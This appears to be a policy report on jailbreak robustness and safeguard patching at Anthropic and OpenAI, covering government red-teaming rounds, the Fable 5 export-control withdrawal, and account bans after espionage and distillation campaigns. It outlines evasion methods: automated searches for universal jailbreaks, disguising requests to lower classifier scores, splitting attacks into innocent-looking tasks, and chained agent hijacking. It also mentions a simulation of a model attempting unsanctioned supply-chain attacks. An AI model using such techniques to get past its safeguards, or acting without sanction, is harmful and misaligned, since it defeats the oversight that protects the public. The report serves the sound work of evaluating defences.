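Testers in the bounty spent about 1,700 hours on the final design without finding a universal jailbreak, but this is weaker evidence of robustness than it sounds. Participants in the public demonstration had found one in about 3,700 hours, and at that rate testers would have a 63% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty had also found universal jailbreaks of the previous design, though only with substantial effort and automated tools.

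The advance in Anthropic's January result was a refusal rate of about one request in 2,000, with resistance to universal jailbreaks comparable to that of the original prototype, which refused 44% of traffic. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the result as the first time Anthropic's method had achieved zero universal jailbreaks, but the prototype had also achieved zero, over more hours of testing.

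Patching had little to do with these gains. Anthropic could have checked questions and answers together, run a low-compute screen first and used a probe in the first release, had it known to. It learned that some of these changes were needed by letting people attack the earlier versions. Anthropic could sell Claude Opus 4 while it rebuilt the filter. A company that could release a filter only once could run the same tests beforehand, but it would have had to hold the model back for more than half a year or keep the weaker filter permanently.

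### After the automated search

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that it had automated the search for universal jailbreaks against such filters. The method succeeded against both Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The queries for the attack on Anthropic's filter cost about $330, but the research behind the attack took months. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help.

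The institute told both companies before it published, and both developed mitigations for this specific attack. It doubted that better classifiers alone would be enough, and recommended that companies also look for suspicious patterns across many requests. The search against Anthropic's filter took about 660,000 queries. The institute ran its attacks on accounts that were exempt from bans, and it expects an ordinary account would have lost access after so many blocked requests. This defence depends on logs and accounts, so a publisher of weights could not use it, however well it designed its safeguards.

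On 19 February, two days after UK AISI published its work, Anthropic set a goal of finding at least as many important jailbreaks internally as all its bounty participants combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October, after comparing an automated red-teaming system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers from April to September. If the comparison holds up, Anthropic can now patch many jailbreaks before any outsider finds them.

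Since June 2026, Anthropic has also had Claude assess each conversation immediately after responding. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) reports that on Fable 5 this method flags 94% of the high-priority conversations that a stronger classifier flags, with a false positive rate of 1%. The assessment comes too late to stop the first harmful answer, but it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed, and Anthropic has used it to improve its other classifiers.

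Fable 5 launched in June with almost all biology blocked, a change from January's low refusal rate. CNAS links such caution to the newer attacks, arguing that defenders often have to block more harmless requests to keep the same level of safety.

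## Safeguard tests of OpenAI's models by the UK AI Security Institute

Between May 2025 and July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) repeatedly attacked the safeguards on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI repaired them between attacks. Unlike in the 2024 rapid-response experiment, the attackers could study each repaired system and try a different attack.

The results can be interpreted in two ways. Each fix may make the next attack harder to find, so that if a provider keeps patching, attacks gradually become too difficult for most people. Or there may always be more attacks to find, so that each fix leaves the provider about as vulnerable as before. Choosing between these interpretations requires some measure of how hard each attack was to find.

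### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long an expert red-teamer takes to find a universal jailbreak. It has published this figure for two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, both tested on biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and use a publicly known weakness in the first system. The second system took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, because the expert had to develop a new jailbreak.

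The gap is probably wider for people without expertise. Anyone can copy a public trick, but inventing one takes skill, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer than 7 hours.

The figure of 40 is still a weak basis for a general claim. It comes from two systems that the institute chose as an example of progress in one of the most heavily defended domains. With only one search on each system, luck could also have affected the result a lot. If the two systems were equally hard to break and success came purely by chance, the second search would last at least 40 times as long as the first in about 2% of cases. The second system was therefore very probably harder to break, but the true ratio could easily be 10 or 200. The test also measures only whether the model complied, not whether its answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them.

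Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's red-teaming, calls expert time "a pretty rough metric" and adds figures for other comparisons.

| Comparison | Easier to break | Harder to break | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biology | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | about 40 |
| One system, other harmful requests against biology | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours | about 30 |
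| Recent systems from different providers, biology | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours | about 10 |

The institute attributes gaps like the thirtyfold one within this system mainly to the effort companies put into building, testing and deploying defences for particular kinds of misuse. The model's intelligence can't explain this gap, because the same model received both kinds of request.

The institute also looked for a link between robustness and general capability. With the security company Gray Swan AI, it ran a public competition in which people attacked many models. It then compared each model's resistance to a selection of those attacks with its score on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in robustness. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it understands a disguised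 request that a weaker monitor does not.

The competition did not measure what companies spent, so the 0.097 figure shows only that capability explains little. The case for investment comes from the institute's work with the companies and from comparisons like the one within a single system. Some of the gap in that comparison may reflect the subject, since the institute notes that topics with few harmless uses are easier for a company to block. But the finding about capability undercuts a hope that Davies recalls from the field's early days, that smarter models would understand when someone was trying to misuse them.

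The institute credits the progress in biology to better safety training, real-time monitoring, and more work on finding and quickly fixing universal jailbreaks.

### ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

In May 2025 the institute began attacking the biology safeguards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The work continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

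According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI's internal guidance on biological misuse, and versions of the models without some of their guardrails. They could also read the reasoning that OpenAI's safety monitors produced when judging a conversation. OpenAI turned off account bans for the testers and disabled selected safeguards so they could attack one layer at a time.

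The two teams met about once a week, and the institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI retrained its classifiers to address some of the weaknesses and changed how it enforced its policies to address others. It also closed holes in the product's configuration that had let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation, and tested its monitors against a set of universal jailbreaks that the institute had found.

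The institute attacked the safeguards again after each set of repairs, so an outside body was checking the fixes. According to OpenAI, the institute thought the full set of safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. An ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing because of that many flags.

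That is good evidence that patching can make attacks harder, at least in biology. Attacks were still feasible for some, since the institute's automated attack of February 2026 beat GPT-5's input classifier.

In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Its testers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an outsider control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, its fastest reported repair from this period. The fix was probably quick partly because engineers can remove a software flaw outright, whereas a classifier has to be trained to recognise a jailbreak and its variants.

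OpenAI put more than 5,000 hours of other testing into its biology safeguards, but SC Media reported that at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken GPT-5. These claims don't necessarily contradict the institute's assessment. Davies explains that when a company has concentrated its defences on a few kinds of request, its model can look very robust in official documents and still produce something offensive for a user on social media.

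### GPT-5.5 and the fix nobody could check

By April 2026 the institute was also testing OpenAI's safeguards against people using its models for hacking, and the models had become much better at hacking. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4. It also completed a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company network in 2 of 10 attempts. These tests measured the model's abilities in a controlled setting, and ordinary users might not have had access to them.

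In a separate test of the safeguards, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak after six hours of work. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-5.5 that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request the company had supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify whether the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI gave it to test had a configuration problem.

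OpenAI also had evidence from separate campaigns by outside red-teamers. The launch configuration blocked every serious hacking jailbreak that these testers had found and verified. In biology, persistent experts jailbroke the model itself, but a separate classifier caught the high-priority jailbreaks. These results show that the launch version stopped known attacks, but not whether another six hours of expert work would have produced a new one. The institute's retest might have revealed that.

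The episode shows a drawback of safeguards that a provider can change at any time. OpenAI could alter GPT-5.5's defences before and after launch, so an outside test could be out of date by the time the model was released. Someone who tests released weights knows that the downloaded copies will not change. The provider's ability to patch therefore benefits the public more if testers can examine each important change, which requires both goodwill and working access.

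Six hours is also much longer than the 10 minutes Davies gave for requests outside biology in 2025. OpenAI had strengthened its hacking safeguards with each launch since February 2026, which may help explain the difference. The comparison is loose, though, because Davies did not name the earlier model and the requests may have been quite different.

### GPT-5.6 and the jailbreaks in every round

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 more before release than it had tested any earlier model. It first offered the model as a preview and kept testing during that period. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, describes three separate testing efforts.

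Four private red-teaming organisations began testing on 3 June and continued for more than a month. They could see how the classifiers labelled each attempt and read the safety monitor's reasoning, access that real attackers would not have. OpenAI adjusted its policies and safeguards as the reports arrived, and it says it addressed every finding before launch.

OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip. It tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's capability. The attacks on Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic studied had reduced that model's performance much more. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak at first succeeded on 10% of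 tasks. After OpenAI added further defences, it succeeded on none.

The drop from 10% to zero is a good result for a patch, but it applies to only one attack, which OpenAI already knew about. The institute's own rounds were a harder test. Its testers had the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels. They found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some let the model work through long tasks such as finding weaknesses in software and writing code to exploit them, and the jailbreaks appeared to preserve the model's abilities on public hacking benchmarks.

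By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported. The institute expected more red-teaming to find similar ones. OpenAI's account includes no outside test of the last repairs, but the institute had bypassed the safeguards again after each earlier set of repairs.

These results came despite tighter safeguards. OpenAI estimated that the hacking safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models. It acknowledged that the safeguards would interfere with some harmless work, and it let users in ChatGPT and its coding tool retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

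Hacking requests also seem harder to police than biology requests. On sets of deliberately difficult cases, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology examples but only 80.6% of the hacking ones. The two sets may differ in difficulty, so the gap is only suggestive. But a request to find a flaw in a program can look the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker, and OpenAI allows much of this work because defenders need it.

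### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release of its next major model, Astra, by several weeks while it strengthened its protections. Astra was the first model that the company placed at its highest level of hacking capability.

Four private red-teaming organisations again tested the safeguards. OpenAI reports that this time none found a jailbreak that met its criteria, which required an attack to get past the company's policies while leaving the model able to do useful work. The same kind of testing had produced findings on GPT-5.6 two months earlier, so this is the best evidence so far that OpenAI's hacking safeguards have become harder to attack.

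The comparison has weaknesses. OpenAI changed how it graded jailbreaks between the two models and does not say how long the Astra tests lasted. Astra's testers could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, but OpenAI does not say they could read the monitor's reasoning, as it did for GPT-5.6's testers. In its own searches, with access to both the model's reasoning and the internal policies, OpenAI did find new jailbreaks that needed fixing.

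OpenAI's account of jailbreak testing for Astra includes no round by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the most successful outside attacker. The system card does include work by AISI, but it concerns the model's alignment and how well people can monitor its reasoning. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a pre-release test of what the model would attempt on its own, with the hacking classifiers turned off.

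The institute disabled the safeguards again for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published in December 2026. Both models solved a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, which the institute calls its hardest yet. The result indicates how much an attacker could gain by getting past the safeguards, but not how hard that would be.

Astra's stronger protection came with more refusals of harmless requests in at least one outside test. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. In cybersecurity, defenders often need a working demonstration of a security flaw to decide what to repair first. On a set of tasks that involved writing such demonstrations, Astra completed 2.4% under OpenAI's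 standard safeguards and 92% under the looser safeguards for vetted users.

### Rising prices or an endless supply

The two readings are compatible, because attacks can take more effort to find even if there are always more of them. The important question is then whether the effort required rises fast enough.

The formula from earlier in this report, L / (S + L), gives a rough estimate of how much the fortyfold gain in expert time helps. Suppose a provider blocks every jailbreak one day after an attacker finds it. If each search takes 10 minutes, the attacker has a working jailbreak 99% of the time. If each search takes 7 hours, the attacker still has one 77% of the time. To reduce that to 22%, the provider would have to patch within two hours or make each search take about 85 hours.

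That calculation overstates the risk from most attackers. The institute's experts had inside information and no fear of losing their accounts, so a novice on an ordinary account would take much longer. Bans may add more to a novice's search time than any patch does. The calculation is more realistic for a skilled group with a supply of fresh accounts, or for anyone who receives a working jailbreak from such a group.

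The attackers in these tests have also improved. Davies says that whenever defenders made progress over two years of testing, the institute's team came up with more sophisticated attacks, and OpenAI notes that its private testers carry their techniques from one launch to the next. If experts still need several hours to break the safeguards, that could therefore mean that the safeguards have not improved, or that safeguards and experts have improved together. In the second case, attackers who have not kept up with the experts would find the newer models harder to break. The models have also become more useful to criminals, so an attack that takes the same six hours gives them more than it used to.

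After three months of repairs to the biology safeguards in 2025, the institute needed sophisticated methods to get past them, and a provider could probably detect those methods. In hacking, the institute found another universal jailbreak in every later round of testing, despite OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.6. One plausible explanation is that patches can be broader in biology. A company can block a broad area of dangerous biology without inconveniencing its users too much, which stops many related attacks at once. In hacking, harmless requests are so similar to harmful ones that a patch may have to be narrow, which leaves related attacks open. The apparent progress with Astra fits this explanation, since it followed new training of the model itself and stricter limits on what ordinary users can do.

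The rounds on GPT-5.6 could have shown more directly whether fixes make new attacks harder to develop. If the same testers, with the same access, took 6 hours in the first round, 15 in the second and 40 in the third, the fixes would be making attacks harder to develop. If they took about 6 hours every time, the fixes would only be blocking the attacks already found. OpenAI's published summary says attacks were "often developed within hours" but doesn't separate the rounds, so readers can't tell which pattern occurred.

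## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

OpenAI did much of its repair work before launch, with testers who reported privately. In June 2026, Anthropic had to repair Claude Fable 5 after releasing it, while under an order from the US government. Within 22 days of the launch, Anthropic had withdrawn the model worldwide, retrained a classifier and brought the model back.

### One model, two products

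On 9 June Anthropic released one model under two names. It gave Mythos 5, without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, to a small group of companies in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. It released Fable 5 to the general public with its safeguards on.

The difference was mainly a set of classifiers designed to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in under 5% of sessions.

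In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. Another outside partner tried harmful hacking requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. However, the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing, and Anthropic wrote at launch that it probably could not rule such jailbreaks out.

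Anthropic therefore planned to catch some attacks after they began, and required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. This means customers give up some privacy to make quick patching possible. With the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic let eligible businesses return to having no data kept while it built a system that stores the records in the customer's own cloud.

### From a phone call to an outage

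Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, stress-tested Fable 5 in its first days on the market and found a way to make it identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

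There are conflicting accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. People on Anthropic's side say the company had no warning before a 1 p.m. Eastern time call that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down.

The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. US export rules treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even within the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all users.

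Willison (2026) ran a script that greeted Fable 5 about once a minute. The script got its last reply at 9:57 p.m. Eastern time and an error message at 9:59, a little over four and a half hours after the order arrived. The error message recommended Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's briefing for clients, calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. A single letter to the company ended access worldwide in an evening, which no government could do with weights that people have already downloaded. The reported bypass was usable for less than four days because the model was withdrawn.

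The withdrawal also took the model away from every user, though the rule concerned only some of them. Anthropic put its users in the hundreds of millions. Checking passports at sign-up would have solved only part of the problem. Greenberg Traurig points out that the rules can also apply to a foreign employee who uses the model through a company's internal software, where the provider may see only the company's account.

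Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but talks ended on Tuesday without agreement. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no company knows how to build. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that officials trusted, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first.

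The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Reuters saw the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and The Express Tribune carried the Reuters account in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, deal with them and tell the government about malicious activity. The department kept the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

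### How much the bypass gave away

The government's order gave no details of its concern, so the case for it comes mostly from unnamed officials. One told Axios that other companies' models did not reach the bar that Mythos had set, which would explain why only Anthropic faced controls. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* describes the underlying worry that if American researchers could get past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too.

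Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers no special advantage. Its statement of 12 June mentioned only a few minor flaws that were already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's longer account, adds that in one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, at least eight including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

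Anthropic had a large financial stake in that comparison. But Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security and a member of a Commerce Department technical advisory committee, read Amazon's report and reached much the same view. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used code with publicly known or deliberately planted flaws, and that the model did ordinary defensive work. Anthropic had sent her the report, but she told The Atlantic, in a passage Willison quotes, that the company was not paying her.

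Dozens of other security experts signed an open letter against the controls. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, so the letter is better evidence that other models have such abilities than of what Amazon found.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic was asking what an attacker had gained, which was very little on the published evidence. Officials seem to have been asking what the bypass implied about the filter. A classifier that misses one request it should block may miss a worse one, and testing on known and planted flaws can't show whether the same technique would have unlocked Fable 5's more dangerous skills. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of them. It also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which belongs to the department that issued the order, tested the safeguards from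 before and after the repair and agreed that both were extremely strong. That makes the government's fear less likely to have been right, though Anthropic is the source for the endorsement.

The safeguards may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 launched, after Anthropic gave Mythos to more organisations than the government had approved. Anthropic had also fought the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some export limits on AI may be justified, questioned whether security concerns or hostility to Anthropic had driven the decision. If other motives mattered, a perfect patch on the first day might not have kept the model online.

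Withdrawing a model does not block help that people can also get from released weights. While Fable 5 was offline, anyone with Kimi K2.7's weights could still get the help that Amazon's researchers had obtained, so for that kind of help the shutdown protected almost nobody. Any benefit would have come from blocking access to abilities that Fable 5 had and released models lacked, which a better jailbreak might have reached.

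### A scale for jailbreaks

After the dispute, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common way to grade jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank flaws in ordinary software. The draft that Anthropic published after Fable 5's return covers only hacking and scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

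| Criterion | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Weaker, widely available models can do the same | It speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it help with? | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns it into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
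| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of it? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The four scores combine into a severity level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if the formula seems to underrate the danger, but they can't lower it. For the worst jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

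Capability gain matters more than the other criteria, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated level 0, however broad, easy and public it is. If Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right, Amazon's finding would probably be rated level 0.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. One that does so today scores zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

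By this logic, every capable open-weight release lowers the severity of some jailbreaks on hosted models. That is reasonable if the score is supposed to measure how much harm a patch could prevent, since blocking Fable 5 from doing what Kimi does freely prevents little harm. But it also lets each company excuse its own failure by pointing to the others' models, and the company under scrutiny may be the one that runs the comparison. In June, Anthropic and the government disagreed about this baseline. With a shared scale, they would have known which question to argue about, but they would still have needed tests that both sides trusted.

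### The patch and the safety margin

Anthropic worked with the government on a retrained classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker. The company has not said when the classifier was ready. It had earlier expected to make most such adjustments within 1 to 10 days, so much of Fable 5's time offline was probably due to negotiation.

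The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The 99% figure is evidence against the first prediction, but the extra false positives support the second.

The false positives result from what Anthropic calls a safety margin. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous request has to look very innocent to get through. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

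Suppose, for example, that a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it looks, and that a jailbreak disguises a request well enough to lower its score by 30 points.

| Request | Score | If the filter blocks from 60 up | If the filter blocks from 35 up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the mistake in a sorting program | 10 | Answered | Answered |
| Repair the security flaws in a file | 40 | Answered | Blocked |
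| Write code that exploits a flaw | 80 | Blocked | Blocked |
| The exploit request, disguised | 50 | Answered | Blocked |
| The repair request, disguised | 10 | Answered | Answered |

With the threshold at 60, a disguised request for an exploit gets through. Lowering the threshold to 35 creates a safety margin between 35 and 60, which blocks that request but also blocks an honest programmer's request to repair a file.

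The disguised repair request resembles what Anthropic says happened in June. A jailbreak got past the filter, but it only unlocked work that the filter was blocking as a precaution. A stronger disguise that took 50 points off the exploit request's score would lower it to 30 and get the request past even the stricter filter.

Whether the margin is worthwhile depends partly on how many legitimate users it affects. If programmers send 1,000 repair requests for every disguised exploit request, the lower threshold blocks 1,000 harmless requests to stop one attack. That may be worth it when the attack could do enormous damage and the blocked users still get an answer from Opus 4.8. It is hard to justify if the attacker can get the same help from Kimi.

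Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything, to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive. Users therefore sometimes pay for requests that were blocked by mistake. As of September 2026, Anthropic charged for blocks in biology, distillation and the development of advanced language models, where it says its false positive rates are lowest. It did not charge for cybersecurity blocks, which suggests that the cybersecurity classifier still made more mistakes.

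A developer that releases a model's weights could train the model to refuse just as cautiously, but that caution would last only until annoyed users removed it by fine-tuning.

### Old jailbreaks on new models

The security company 0DIN keeps a catalogue of known jailbreaks and tries them on each new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension cut the Fable 5 test short, so 11 is a minimum.

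Fable 5 was probably harder to jailbreak than Opus 4.8. If it had been just as weak, the shortened test would have found only about one in eight of the jailbreaks that worked on it. Some of the gain presumably came from the wide safety margin, which blocked many harmless requests along with the attacks.

The 11 successes are harder to interpret. Hall does not say which harmful subjects the jailbreaks unlocked or how large the catalogue was, so the success rate is unknown. Anthropic's outside partner had found that none of 30 public techniques worked on harmful hacking requests. Both results could be right if 0DIN's jailbreaks worked on other subjects or needed a longer conversation. Replaying old attacks also can't measure how long a skilled person would need to find a new one. 0DIN sells testing tools, and Hall uses the numbers to argue that companies need systematic testing against catalogues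 like 0DIN's, although the falling count gives little reason for alarm.

Hall also gives a different cause for the government's order: a jailbreak published by someone known as Pliny the Liberator. Anthropic disputes that this was a real jailbreak of its safety systems. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company said that Pliny had got the model to answer requests it would normally refuse but had not defeated the separate classifiers, that the answers contained only publicly available information, and that some had not come from Fable 5. CyberScoop reports that both Pliny's claim and Amazon's report alarmed the administration. The evidence for Amazon's role is much stronger, since Axios, Herrera and Nolan, and Anthropic all trace the order to Amazon's report.

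### Loosening the filters

Anthropic first changed Fable 5's safeguards before the suspension, when it gave up its hidden safeguard against helping people train advanced language models. In a message that Willison reproduces, the company said it had hidden the safeguard because attackers can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be sturdier and takes longer to build. A hidden one, it said, could be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests. Anthropic admitted that this had been the wrong trade-off. Hiding a safeguard also makes it harder for the provider to correct, because users can't report false positives they don't know about.

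Users often complained about the biology filter. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that over-blocking had become a running joke, and some users had their sessions stop in the middle of a task. On 7 August Anthropic introduced the retrained filter, which cut handovers by about 85%.

Most questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now reach Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5, so professional biologists have gained much less than patients and students.

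A provider can loosen a filter in two ways. In the example above, Anthropic could raise the threshold from 35 to 60, which would allow the legitimate repair request but also the disguised exploit. Or it could keep the threshold and train a better classifier that gives the repair request a score of 15. Anthropic describes the August change mainly as the second kind, with a classifier that better distinguishes harmless from risky biology. It says it checked that the filter still generally catches dangerous requests. But it published a number only for the blocks it removed, so outsiders can't tell whether the new filter misses more attacks than the old one.

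Anthropic took longer to relax the hacking filter. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the next version's cybersecurity safeguards interrupt users of Anthropic's coding tool about 60% less often per session. Part of this reduction came from a change in the rules, although Anthropic presents it as a reduction in false positives. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for flaws in software, but not to write code that exploits them. Requests for penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts) still go to an Opus model.

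In June, most of what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do was find flaws. Anthropic spent part of that month training a classifier to block this, but within months it was an ordinary use of the product. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 help reconcile the two decisions, because they had always treated the search for flaws as dangerous mainly when other widely available models could not find them. As those models improve, including the open-weight ones, there is less reason to block the same request, and a hosted provider can adjust its filter to match. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak in either version.

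## Account bans after espionage and copying campaigns

A provider can monitor usage across many requests and ban accounts without retraining a classifier or changing the model. Anthropic has described two large cases that tested these tools: a state-linked spying operation in 2025, and the mass copying of Claude's answers by Chinese AI companies in 2026.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its coding tool, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

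Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude needed one to four hours to scan a target, find a weakness and get in. In another, it spent two to six hours copying a database and sorting the contents by intelligence value. Refusal training did not prevent this, because the operators posed as security testers and each task looked legitimate by itself. The sustained volume of the group's activity, which peaked at several requests per second, led to its detection.

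Anthropic then spent ten days working out how far the operation extended. It banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. Ten days is quick for an investigation, but by the times above the group could go from a first scan to a sorted database in 3 to 10 hours. Anthropic gives no start date or number of accounts, so outsiders can't tell how long the group worked unnoticed, which is what they would most need to know to judge the monitoring.

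Before the bans, the group had taken login details, system configurations and other sensitive data. It also appears to have passed its access to the victims' networks on to other teams. Banning a Claude account does not remove a back door from a victim's network, so the warnings to victims may have done more good than the bans. Claude's mistakes probably helped the victims too. It often overstated its findings, and some of the passwords it claimed to have obtained did not work.

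The bans did not stop the method from spreading. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that every type of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals, now works in a similar way. One criminal group went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A ban that follows days of investigation comes too late to prevent a theft like that, though it can prevent later ones. Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only cases with enough detail to study, so the total number of such bans is higher.

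### Copying through thousands of accounts

The copying campaigns were large-scale distillation. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges, or about 670 per account.

A filter for dangerous content has little reason to block the requests used to copy a model. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless by itself. It becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Only someone who can compare many accounts will see this pattern, so copying is the clearest case for monitoring.

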